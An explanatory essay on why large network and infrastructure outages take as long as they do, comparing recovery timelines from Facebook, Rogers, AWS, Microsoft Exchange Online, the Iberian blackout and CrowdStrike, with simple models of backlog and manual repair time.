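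Martinho and Strickx report in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that Cloudflare saw a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. About ten minutes later, Cloudflare's resolver could no longer find facebook.com. Facebook's DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. Apps and users kept retrying, and DNS services around the world handled about 30 times as many queries as usual.

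Facebook's engineers normally reached the data centres over the network that had just failed, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. The company's out-of-band access, which lets engineers reach equipment without using the main network, was also down, and Facebook did not explain why. It sent engineers to the data centres, one of them in Santa Clara, California, according to press reports. Even after they arrived, they needed time to start work because Facebook had designed the buildings and routers to resist tampering by people with physical access. Routes began to reappear at about 21:00, and facebook.com could be found again at 21:20. Engineers then restored the services gradually to avoid a surge in load.

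The best account of an operator locked out of its own network is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, lost mobile, landline or internet service. Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. It had first rated the project as high risk, but its risk algorithm lowered the rating to low for this phase because the previous phases had gone well. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval.

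At 04:43 Eastern time they deleted a filter from the routers that feed traffic into the core of the network. These routers then passed on far more routing information than the core routers could process. The core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and they began failing within minutes.

The management network ran over the same core, so staff working remotely lost access to it. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Most employees also used Rogers phones and Rogers internet at home, which made it hard to assemble a response team. Staff reached the operations centre after two hours and seven minutes. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending SIM cards from rival networks to its remote sites so that staff there could talk to the engineers running the response. It also had to send technicians to log in to routers in person.

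Without the routers' error logs, engineers did not identify the cause for about 14 hours. At 06:00 the chief technology officer warned two competitors about a possible cyberattack. The engineers knew a recent change was probably responsible, but Rogers had made several that night and two looked suspicious. They first worked on reversing the wrong one, and concentrated on the core routers that had crashed instead of the ones that were flooding them. Once they knew the cause, they restored service to the first customers in under two hours, at 20:32. Service returned to the rest through the night, and the reviewers put the end of the outage at 07:00 on 9 July.

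Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, had a similar failure on 8 November 2023. Shortly after four in the morning, it received a flood of routing information following a software upgrade elsewhere in an international network it was connected to. Unlike the core routers at Rogers, Optus's routers limited how much they accepted. About 90 of them reached the limit and disconnected themselves from the network, as the manufacturer's default settings required. Around 10 million people lost service.

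The limit stopped the routers from crashing, but it left many of them unreachable remotely, and Optus had to send staff to sites around the country to reconnect or restart some by hand. Service started to return in the early afternoon and was largely back after about 14 hours. The review of the Rogers outage recommends overload limits as a basic safeguard, and they probably would have prevented that outage. Optus's experience suggests that engineers also need a way to reach routers after a limit is triggered.

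| Outage | Could the operator send commands remotely? | Partial restoration | Full restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2008 | Yes, to its own routers | About 1.5 hours | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Dyn, 2016 | Yes | About 2 hours (first wave) | About 9 hours (both waves) |
| Fastly, 2021 | Yes | 49 minutes | 2 hours 48 minutes |
| Cloudflare, July 2025 | Yes | About 30 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Yes | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |
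| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Yes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| CenturyLink, 2018 | Not to many sites | 37 to 44 hours | About 56 hours |
| Facebook, 2021 | No | 5 hours 40 minutes | Later the same day |
| Rogers, 2022 | No | 15 hours 49 minutes | About 26 hours |
| Optus, 2023 | Not to some routers | About 9 hours | About 14 hours |

Every operator that kept remote access partly restored service within a little over three hours, while those that lost it took at least five and a half. The gap is large, but ten famous outages are a small sample, and the operators differ in other ways. Three of the four slow operators are national telecommunications companies with equipment spread across a continent, whereas most of the fast ones are internet companies that change their settings all day and are well practiced at reversing them.

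Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause and under two more to restore its first customers, so diagnosis took up nearly nine-tenths of the wait. At Fastly it took about four-fifths, or 40 minutes out of 49. The proportions are similar, but Rogers needed about 21 times as long to diagnose the fault. Losing remote access seems to have done most of its harm by depriving engineers of the logs and measurements needed for diagnosis. The usual picture of engineers who know the fix but can't deliver it is therefore somewhat misleading. CenturyLink's engineers needed 17 hours to find one faulty card, and the filters that eventually worked would have been just as easy to write on the first morning.

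### Why Facebook took seven times as long as Fastly

Fastly and Facebook failed within four months of each other, and the two outages started in nearly the same way. At each company, an unnoticed bug turned a single routine change into a global failure. Both companies had skilled engineers who were alerted almost immediately, and neither was dealing with an attacker or damaged equipment. Yet partial restoration took 49 minutes at Fastly and 340 minutes at Facebook.

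The bug at Fastly affected the software that delivers web pages. Servers in most of the network returned errors, but they stayed connected and accepted new settings from the control plane, so engineers could remotely disable the customer's configuration everywhere. At Facebook, the command took down the backbone, which carried everything else, including the control plane, the DNS that internal tools relied on and the engineers' own connections. The servers were undamaged, but engineers could not reach the routers remotely to restore the backbone.

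If Facebook's engineers had found the cause in 40 minutes, as Fastly's did, five hours would remain for travel, getting through physical security and repairing the backbone by hand. Facebook did not publish how long each step took, so any division of the time between them is a guess. Differences in how the two companies restart their services can explain little of the gap between their recovery times. Facebook had to bring enormous data centres back under load carefully, whereas a CDN server can deliver pages as soon as its software works, but the 340 minutes end when DNS worked again, before most of Facebook's load had returned.

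If this reading is right, repair time depends less on the size of the original mistake than on whether the mistake affects something the repair depends on. Operators can check this before a change by asking which tools they would need to reverse it and whether those tools would still work if the change went wrong. Facebook's engineers had rehearsed for large failures, but never for the loss of the whole backbone.

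### What it takes to keep a way in

Rogers now has a management network that is physically and logically separate from the one its customers use. It bought backup connections from other companies for its operations centre and remote sites, and gave its incident teams phones on rival networks. Xona Partners recommends the same to other operators and suggests satellite links for remote sites. These measures use existing technology, but separate access can still fail, as Facebook's out-of-band access did. A separate network may share something with the main one that nobody has noticed, such as a DNS server, a login system or a cable. The only reliable way to find out is to turn the main network off during a drill.

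Many routers have a cheaper safeguard than a second network. They can be set to restore their previous configuration unless the engineer confirms a change within a few minutes. If the change cuts the engineer off, they can't confirm it, so the router undoes it. Rogers had not turned this on. The reviewers were unsure whether it would have helped with the routers at fault, and it could have helped only if staff had not yet confirmed the change when the core went down. It also wouldn't help with a fault like CenturyLink's, which wasn't caused by a change.

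An intruder might also use any additional way into a network. Facebook's engineers defended the physical security that had slowed them down, arguing that it protects the company every day while outages of this kind are rare. That is a reasonable choice for accidents, but it is harder to judge against a capable attacker, who could use the operator's emergency access to take control of the recovery.

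### How common these failures are

Only a small share of internet failures involve an operator losing control of its own equipment. Cloudflare's *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026), a review of disruptions the company observed, concentrates on power failures, natural disasters and government shutdowns. The previous quarter was similar. Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* reports that a typhoon near Guam caused the longest outage, and that the most frequent outages were shutdowns the government of Sudan ordered during exam periods.

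Rollback is of little use in any of these cases. After a storm, crews have to repair power lines and cables. In a government shutdown, the operator could usually restore service quickly but isn't allowed to, so the outage lasts as long as the order does. The durations in these reports are therefore a poor measure of how fast engineers can reverse a mistake. Cloudflare's method also looks for drops in traffic from whole countries or networks, so it would normally miss many of the failures discussed above, such as an outage at a single website or cloud service whose users are still online.

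### Customers who can switch to another network

Users do not always have to wait for the failed operator. A company that buys connections from two providers can send its traffic through the second when the first goes down, and BGP often makes the switch automatically. *On Large-scale IP service Disruptions Dependencies*, a 2023 conference paper by Arouna, Livadariu and colleagues, measured how well this worked in three incidents: a 2019 leak in which Verizon spread false routes from a smaller provider, a CenturyLink outage in August 2020 (separate from the one in 2018), and a 2021 failure at the London Internet Exchange, where hundreds of networks connect to one another.

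The CenturyLink outage was the most severe of the three. It began when the company sent a faulty filtering rule to its own routers, and it lasted more than eight hours. CenturyLink eventually had to ask other large carriers to disconnect from it. Arouna and colleagues compared routing tables from before, during and after the outage, and found that 88 per cent of the networks they tracked changed the provider through which others reached them. Most used existing backup links, and only a small share relied on previously unseen links.

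The study also used test messages between pairs of networks to see which could still communicate. In the worst period of the CenturyLink outage, 8 per cent of the pairs lost contact. Of the 27,000 networks in this part of the study, 80 per cent recovered within 15 minutes, although CenturyLink itself needed hours. After the London failure, about 85 per cent of pairs recovered quickly.

Those 15 minutes are not comparable with the times in the table, because a successful test message shows only that a path exists. The path may be slow or crowded, and services that ran on the failed operator's own equipment are still down. A backup connection through another carrier would have kept a Canadian bank online in July 2022, but it would not have helped anyone reach Facebook in October 2021, because the only servers with Facebook's data were behind the failed backbone.

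DNS can have backups too. After Cloudflare's July outage, the Internet Society (2025) pointed out that users can set their devices to query more than one lookup service for free. On 5 May 2026 DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain, published faulty digital signatures, and millions of names became unreachable for services that check signatures. Cloudflare reported that its resolver reduced the effect by continuing to give out stored answers that had expired. A backup helps less when the provider controls the customer's addresses. Tuber and Trumic, in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe how a change at Cloudflare withdrew the routes of customers who had brought their own internet addresses to its network. Those customers' servers had no fault that their staff could repair.

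Large networks benefit most from this because they tend to have several providers. Arouna and colleagues found that small networks were more likely to fail in every incident they studied, often because they connected through a chain of other networks that had only a single link at some point. In the CenturyLink outage, more than half of the affected networks had all of their addresses affected, and most of these were customers of CenturyLink's customers. Many of them had no contract with CenturyLink, whose mistake had taken them offline, and may not have known that they depended on it.

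## Does service return once the fault is removed?

Fixing the fault that caused an outage does not always restore service. Fastly's service returned within minutes of the fix. But work builds up during an outage, and much of it reaches the servers at once when service resumes. If they can't handle the load, they fail again and the outage continues.

### How an outage keeps itself going

In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this kind of outage a metastable failure. It begins when a trigger, such as a brief network fault or a burst of visitors, overloads a system that was running normally but had too little spare capacity to absorb the shock. The system would recover from an ordinary overload once the trigger was gone, but in a metastable failure the overload creates more work, and this sustaining loop soon produces enough load to keep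 the system down without the trigger.

The most familiar loop comes from repeated requests. Suppose, in an example much like one in the paper, that a database can answer 300 queries a second and a website sends it 280. The website repeats a query once if it gets no answer within a second. A network fault then disconnects the two for ten seconds. When the connection returns, the database receives 280 new queries a second plus up to 280 repeats, or as many as 560 in all. It answers late, so the website gives up on nearly every query and repeats it, and the database spends much of its time on queries the website has already abandoned. The website stays down until someone reduces the load, even though the network is working again.

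If the website had been sending 140 queries a second, the repeats would have raised the load only to 280, and the database would have caught up without help. So a database that can answer 300 queries a second is certain to recover by itself only if its normal load is below 150. Few companies want to leave half their servers idle, and Bronson and colleagues point out that operators often choose to run in the vulnerable range because it is more efficient.

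A cache, which keeps recent answers in fast memory, can create a similar loop. Many websites use one so that perhaps only one query in ten reaches the database. If the cache loses its contents, the database suddenly receives ten times its usual load. It may then be too slow to refill the cache, and the load stays high until the cache is refilled.

For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang and colleagues searched companies' public incident reports and found about twenty such outages, lasting from an hour and a half to roughly three days. They classed at least four of the 15 major Amazon Web Services outages of the preceding decade as metastable. Public reports probably leave out many shorter ones. The most common remedy was to shed load, which means refusing some customers so that the system can catch up with the rest. Engineers can find this hard during an outage because they temporarily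 have to turn away customers the servers could have accepted.

### Exchange Online, November 2026

On 12 November 2026 most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes for most of a day. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* notes that Microsoft's network stayed reachable throughout, unlike Facebook's in 2021, so the length of the outage needs another explanation.

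The fault was in the gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on to the mailboxes. In July, Microsoft had started installing a defective update to Windows on these servers. The defect made processor cores compete for a lock, which lets only one core at a time use a shared piece of data (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Under heavy load, this competition used up a server's processing power and memory. The problem was worse on machines with more cores, and Microsoft had run its load tests on machines with fewer.

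The defect did no visible harm for more than three months, until three conditions coincided. First, at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved from another gateway to the one Exchange used, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026). Second, nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server was already carrying about 16 per cent more than its usual share before the Teams traffic arrived. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but the final version, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes it to planned maintenance. Third, North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would not have disrupted service without the defect.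 It found no sign of an attack and says AI tools did not cause the change.

Automatic failover, which moves users from a failed server to a working one, then spread the problem. Large services rely on it to survive the loss of a few machines every day, but here every working server had the same defect, so the extra users pushed those servers towards the same failure. If four servers in five stop responding, the fifth has to carry five times its normal load.

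Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), by the network analyst Doug Madory, tracks the collapse from outside, using traffic records from many broadband providers. Traffic to Santiago and Chicago fell first, at 17:33 and 17:34 UTC. Traffic to London, Brazil and India had also fallen by 17:52. The partitions meant to contain failures in Microsoft's network didn't stop this one. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the gateway servers eventually stopped responding.

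Millions of phones and computers kept trying to connect. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68 per cent above normal for the time of day, while responses from Microsoft fell to about 73 per cent below normal. Whenever engineers brought servers back, waiting users overwhelmed them again. Microsoft had automated recovery tools, but had not designed them for a failure this broad.

Infoblox calls this a metastable failure, and much of the evidence fits. Microsoft Teams moved its traffic off the failing gateway again, which removed one of the triggers, and the North American peak passed. Connection attempts eased overnight, but responses stayed low in most places until the next morning. However, the defect was also still there all night, so this isn't a pure case. When an update removed the defect, attempts jumped again as waiting devices reconnected, and this time service came back. That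 suggests the loop depended on the defect as well as on the waiting users. It is hard to tell from outside whether Microsoft could have recovered earlier by admitting only a fraction of those users.

Unlike Fastly and Cloudflare, Microsoft had no single recent change to roll back, and Constantin reports that Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo an update from several months earlier. Engineers had to find the defect and then write a new update that returned the affected part of Windows to its previous state.

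Installing the update was slow too. Microsoft explains that engineers had to restart a very large number of unresponsive servers before they could apply it, then restart them again to activate it. They updated half or more of a region's equipment at a time. Smaller batches would normally be safer, but the first few repaired servers would presumably have received all the region's waiting traffic.

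Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered sooner than Exchange because they could move traffic to other network paths. Exchange could not do this on the same scale, so its users had to wait for the repair. The other three services had some failures or slowness early on, and their features that needed Exchange data stayed impaired for longer.

Sources give several durations for this outage. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reports both Microsoft's count and his own organisation's experience. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) gives the times in the final report.

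| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since Microsoft's start |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's start of the impact | 12 November, 16:20 | 0 |
| Worldwide traffic starts to collapse | 12 November, 17:35 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Email reaches Redmond's organisation again | 13 November, about 10:00 | 17 hours 40 minutes |
| Worldwide traffic starts to recover | 13 November, about 11:20 | 19 hours |
| Microsoft's end of the impact | 13 November, 16:10 | 23 hours 50 minutes |
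| Microsoft declares the incident resolved | 14 November, 04:15 | 35 hours 55 minutes |

Microsoft and Infoblox probably give different start times because they measured different things. Microsoft counts from the first effect on its service. Madory added up traffic from many providers, and a few failing servers would hardly show in that total, especially while failover was still moving their users to working servers. Microsoft's other statements fit a slow start followed by a sudden collapse. It says that Teams traffic moved about 15 hours before the outage, which fits a 16:20 start but is more than an hour too short for a 17:35 start. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) relays a statement that the first notice to customers came about 20 minutes after "widespread impact" began, and "widespread" also implies that a narrower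 impact came first.

Redmond and Infoblox both put the outage at nearly 18 hours, but the agreement is a coincidence because Redmond's start and end times are each more than an hour earlier than Infoblox's.

Microsoft kept the incident open for another 12 hours after the impact ended while it watched for a relapse and worked through delayed email (Millward, *Microsoft 365 Outage*, 2026). Even then, service was still recovering for some customers and regions (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Marks Exchange Online, Microsoft 365 Incidents Restored as Recovery Continues*, 2026). Microsoft extended its delivery retry period to 48 hours so that fewer delayed messages would bounce, and it found no permanently lost business email. Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days did expire, and their senders received failure notices.

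### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage more clearly outlasted its original fault. AWS, the largest cloud provider, rents computers and databases to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives separate times for repairing the fault and for recovering the services that depended on DynamoDB, an AWS database.

Many of Amazon's own services rely on its DynamoDB database. Automated programs update DynamoDB's DNS record as servers come and go. On the night of 19 October, one of these programs in the Northern Virginia region was running unusually late and replaced a newer version of the record with an old one. A second program then deleted the old version as out of date, which left DynamoDB's main address in the region pointing to no servers. The error also stopped the automation from correcting the record, so engineers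 had to do it by hand.

| Event | Pacific time | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| The DNS record becomes empty | 19 October, 23:48 | 0 |
| Engineers trace the fault to DNS | 20 October, 00:38 | 50 minutes |
| Engineers restore the record | 20 October, 02:25 | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Customers can start new virtual machines again, within limits | 20 October, 05:28 | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| New machines get their network settings promptly | 20 October, 10:36 | 10 hours 48 minutes |
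| Virtual machine service returns to normal | 20 October, 13:50 | 14 hours 2 minutes |
| Load balancers return to normal | 20 October, 14:09 | 14 hours 21 minutes |
| Operators restore the last data warehouses | 21 October, 04:05 | 28 hours 17 minutes |

Within 15 minutes of the repair, outdated DNS answers had expired and customers could reach DynamoDB again. However, EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, still had a problem. It places new virtual machines only on physical servers on which a management program holds a lease. The program renews these leases through regular checks that depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been lapsing since shortly before midnight.

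When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the program put each failed attempt back in the queue. Amazon calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several measures before they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the program's servers at 04:14. The restarts emptied the queues, and the program had recovered every lease an hour and a quarter later.

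Customers could then start virtual machines, but another program had fallen behind in sending out network settings, so some new machines had no working connection. Load balancers, which divide traffic among a customer's machines, removed machines that failed tests because their settings had not arrived, then restored them when a later test succeeded. This repeated cycling overloaded the testing system. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 09:36 and turned it back on in the afternoon.

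The DNS repair took less than a fifth of the 14 hours and 21 minutes that passed before the load balancers returned to normal. Customers were affected for much longer than the DNS fault lasted, which alone would put this outage in the same class as Fastly's or Cloudflare's. Hicks lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected companies in *The Top Internet Outages of 2025* and says that some disruptions lasted over 15 hours. Some services elsewhere in the world also failed because they relied on the Virginia region.

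If engineers had restored the DNS record within a few minutes, they might have prevented the second phase of the outage, which lasted longer than the first. Leases lapsed gradually, so the management program would have had fewer to renew and might have kept up. Instead, the queue of renewals eventually grew too long for it to clear. Amazon did not say at what point this happened.

### How long a backlog takes to clear

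Even a service that stays up after its return may need a long time to catch up. Let λ be the normal demand per hour, μ the most the service can handle per hour, and D the length of the outage in hours. While the service is down, λD requests pile up. Afterwards it handles μ requests an hour, but λ new ones keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by only μ − λ an hour. The time to clear it is therefore

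T = λD / (μ − λ)

Suppose a payments processor normally receives 100,000 payments an hour and can handle 120,000. After a ten-hour outage, a million payments are waiting. The processor can clear 20,000 of these an hour while keeping up with new payments, so it needs 50 hours to catch up, and full service returns 60 hours after the outage began. Catching up would take 100 hours if capacity were 110 per cent of demand, and ten hours if it were 200 per cent. Halving the length of the outage would also halve the time needed to catch up.

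The formula is accurate only if nobody abandons a request. That is nearly true of email, because the sending server keeps the message and tries again for a day or two. It is mostly false for web searches and video, because people give up and do something else. If customers abandon four-fifths of the waiting payments, the processor catches up in ten hours instead of 50, but its clients lose 800,000 payments or must collect them some other way. A short recovery can mean that the service had plenty of spare capacity or that its users gave up.

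The formula gives a rough estimate of Microsoft's spare capacity for Exchange Online. If no email had moved for 23 hours and 50 minutes and the servers had then cleared the backlog in the 12 hours before Microsoft closed the incident, they would have needed capacity of about three times normal demand. The true figure could be lower, because some email got through during the outage, or higher, if the last delayed message arrived well before Microsoft closed the incident.

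The formula also assumes that waiting does not create more requests. When devices keep retrying, the arrival rate λ rises. If it exceeds the service rate μ, the backlog grows and the service never catches up. This is the simplest form of metastable failure. Operators can end the failure by adding capacity or, usually faster, by limiting how many requests they admit.

Limiting how many users are let back at once slows the return for some of them, but many operators accept that to avoid a relapse. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, which Microsoft uses to deliver many websites and its own services. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to its staff and students, lists the incident as lasting from 11:00 to 19:45 Eastern time. Microsoft had to reload settings on many machines and rebalance the traffic among them, and it did so gradually to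 avoid overloading services as they recovered. Recovery took nearly nine hours, although the fault was an ordinary configuration mistake, much like those that Cloudflare reversed in under an hour.

### Restarting a power grid

Grid operators face a stricter version of this problem. Electricity supply must match demand from second to second, and a grid cannot put customers in a queue. Most large power stations also need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, operators have to start the first station without power from the grid, a procedure called a black start.

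Only some power stations can start without electricity from the grid. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to it, because a small diesel generator or a set of batteries can open the gates, and falling water then turns the turbines. Operators use the first station to energise a line to a second one, and connect nearby customers in blocks to give the generators a steady load. The result is a small working grid, called an island. If operators connect too many customers at once, the generators slow down, protective equipment disconnects them, and the island loses power again. Fridges, heaters and pumps that have been off for hours all start together, so each block can draw more power than it did before the blackout. Operators must also synchronise two islands before joining them.

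Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 Central European Summer Time on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. The panel's factual report, *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), describes a cascade in which high voltage caused generators to disconnect, and losing them raised the voltage further, disconnecting more. It also gives a timeline of the restoration.

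| Event | Time (CEST) | Time since the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| First line from France to Spain carries power again | 12:44 | 11 minutes |
| Line from Morocco to Spain carries power again | 13:04 | 31 minutes |
| First successful black start in Portugal | 16:11 | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| Second successful black start in Portugal | 17:26 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| First line from Spain to Portugal carries power again | 18:36 | 6 hours 3 minutes |
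| Portugal's transmission grid fully restored | 29 April, 00:22 | 11 hours 49 minutes |
| Spain's transmission grid fully restored | 29 April, about 04:00 | About 15.5 hours |

These times are for the high-voltage grid. Homes got power back at different points during that period, and some waited longer. Trains and factories took even longer to return to normal schedules.

Help from neighbouring countries was probably the main reason that restoration took hours and not days. France and Morocco still had power, so Spanish operators could rebuild the grid inwards from both borders while hydroelectric plants restarted separate sections of it in the interior. Portugal had no such help at first, because its only neighbour by land is Spain. It had to rely on its own two black-start plants, whose early attempts failed, and nearly four hours passed before one succeeded. Portuguese operators made faster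 progress in the evening, once Spain could supply power across the border.

The equipment had also survived. Generators disconnect at high voltage to prevent damage, which spread the blackout but let operators restart most of them the same day. Replacing damaged transformers would have taken far longer. Nobody was obstructing the repair either, whereas the attackers in Ukraine in 2022 intended to obstruct repairs.

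Grid operators also did not have to finish diagnosing the failure before they restored service. The panel published its factual report more than five months after the blackout, long after Spain and Portugal had their power back. Restoration plans list which stations to start, which lines to energise and in what order, and they work for many different causes of failure. Microsoft's engineers could not restore service this way, because the servers they restarted still had the defect and failed again. The Spanish operator took a risk by restarting a grid whose failure it didn't fully understand. It limited that risk afterwards by keeping more conventional power stations running to help control voltage.

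Recovery would be slower if a blackout covered the neighbours as well. Spain would then have had to rely on its own black-start plants, as Portugal did in the first hours, and a failed attempt would have delayed it further. Substations and telephone networks also need batteries to keep working without the grid, and many of these last only hours. If a restart takes longer than that, operators begin to lose the controls and communications they need to carry it out.

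## Can the repair be sent over the network, or must someone visit each machine?

Fastly's engineers restored most of their network in 2021 with a single remote command. A remote fix reaches a million machines about as quickly as a hundred. If the machines can't receive it, people have to repair them one at a time, and the length of the outage depends on how many machines there are and how many people can work on them.

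### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that large organisations install on their computers to detect intruders. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sends small configuration files that help the program recognise new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows computers a file with 21 fields where the program expected 20. The mismatch made Falcon read beyond the data it was given, which crashed Windows.

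CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), and computers that connected after that were safe. The rollback was about as fast as those at Fastly and Cloudflare. But computers that already had the file crashed again whenever they restarted, often before they could download the good version. If a machine could not stay online long enough, someone had to start it in a restricted mode, delete the file and restart it, according to CrowdStrike's first alert to customers, *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*.

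Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was far out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help them.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the release |
|---|---|---|
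| CrowdStrike releases the faulty file | 19 July, 04:09 | 0 |
| CrowdStrike withdraws it | 19 July, 05:27 | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| CrowdStrike introduces automated repair techniques | 22 July | About 3 days |
| More than 97 per cent of Windows sensors are online | 25 July, 00:00 | 5 days 20 hours |
| About 99 per cent of Windows sensors are online | 30 July, 00:00 | 10 days 20 hours |

A sensor is one installed copy of Falcon. Reaching 99 per cent took about 200 times as long as withdrawing the file.

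The percentages also make the recovery look more complete than it was. CrowdStrike compared the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update, including those on machines that never crashed. If, for example, the 8.5 million devices were a quarter of the total, and 3 per cent of all sensors were still missing on the sixth day, that would be about a million machines, or 12 per cent of those that had crashed. The 99 per cent figure is harder to interpret because the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so every machine could have been back or several hundred thousand could still have been missing.

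### How labour sets the pace

A simple formula gives the length of a repair that people have to do by hand. Let N be the number of machines, t the hours of work each one takes, W the number of workers and h the hours each of them works in a day. The number of days is then

D = Nt / (Wh)

For example, 40,000 machines at 15 minutes each need 10,000 hours of work. A team of 200 technicians working ten hours a day does 2,000 hours a day, so it finishes in five days. Small changes in the circumstances make a large difference:

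| Change to the example | Days |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Finding and typing in a disk-encryption key adds 10 minutes per machine | 8.3 |
| The machines are at 1,000 sites, each needing three hours of travel | 6.5 |
| Half the machines have users who repair them without a technician | 2.5 |
| Technicians use remote management and spend 3 minutes on each machine | 1 |

Many companies encrypt their computers' disks so that a thief can't read them. To delete the faulty file, a technician first had to unlock the disk, which on Windows usually means typing a 48-digit recovery key. Companies keep these keys in a central directory, and if the directory ran on Windows servers with Falcon installed, technicians had to repair those servers first.

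Remote management can remove most of the work. Many data-centre servers contain a second, very small computer that engineers can reach when the main one won't start, giving them out-of-band access to that machine. In a cloud, engineers can attach a crashed virtual machine's disk to a healthy one and delete the file with a script. Microsoft worked with CrowdStrike on a way to speed up the repair across Microsoft's cloud. Office laptops, airport screens and cash machines rarely have anything similar.

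Users can do some of the repairs themselves if they get clear instructions. Microsoft published a recovery tool within two days, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft Says 8.5 Million Windows Devices Impacted by CrowdStrike Incident*. But self-service requires a user who is present and allowed to change system files. Many employers forbid such changes, and an unattended check-in kiosk has no user to make them.

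At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million machines would need more than 2 million hours of work, or 42,500 technicians for five ten-hour days, which is more than any company has to send. The recovery took days rather than months because the machines belonged to thousands of organisations, most with their own technical staff, who worked at the same time. Some machines also recovered without help after a few restarts. An organisation with many damaged machines and few technicians can therefore take longer to recover than the world as a whole.

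The easiest improvement is to reduce N, the number of machines that need repair. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers control when they receive them. If a faulty file reached only one machine in a hundred before someone noticed, the 200 technicians in the example would finish the repairs in half an hour.

### Why Delta took longer than its rivals

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while American and United were largely back to normal after two or three. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and that the outage cost the airline about $500 million. Delta blamed CrowdStrike for releasing an inadequately tested file to all its customers at once. Delta said it suffered more than other airlines because a majority of its most important applications ran on Windows machines protected by CrowdStrike.

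CrowdStrike and Microsoft replied through their lawyers that Delta's competitors had received the same file and recovered sooner. Both said Delta had turned down offers of free help. Microsoft suggested that the real obstacle was Delta's system for tracking and scheduling crews, which Microsoft said relied on other companies' technology, and that Delta had not modernised its computers as its rivals had. Delta answered that it had spent billions of dollars on its computers. Delta's lawyers said CrowdStrike's chief executive first offered help on the Monday evening, almost four days after the crash. By then, they said, Delta had restored its critical systems, and many of the remaining machines were in secure areas of airports. Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024.

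Other airlines recovered faster, which is good evidence that the faulty file alone did not make a five-day disruption inevitable. Delta may have been slower because it had more critical machines to repair, because its crew software was weaker, or both. Delta said that a crew-tracking tool could not keep up with the number of changes. Each cancelled flight leaves pilots and cabin crew in the wrong city, and the airline has to find them new assignments before later flights can leave. So Delta was probably delayed twice, first while technicians restored the machines and then while the crew system cleared the backlog that had grown during the repairs.

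### The KA-SAT modems and Enercon's wind turbines

CrowdStrike's customers could at least repair their existing machines. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected homes and businesses to KA-SAT, a broadband satellite owned by the US company Viasat. They overwrote data in the modems' memory needed to join the network. Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* reports that the satellite and its ground stations were unharmed, and the network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days.

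Even with the network working, customers whose modems could not join it had no service. Viasat repaired some modems over the air. The company said a factory reset could restore the others too, but that replacing them was more efficient, and it shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to its distributors. In 2023 Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, said that the attack had taken 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline and that thousands never worked again, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. Both accounts can be true, because a modem that could be repaired may be left broken once the customer has a new one.

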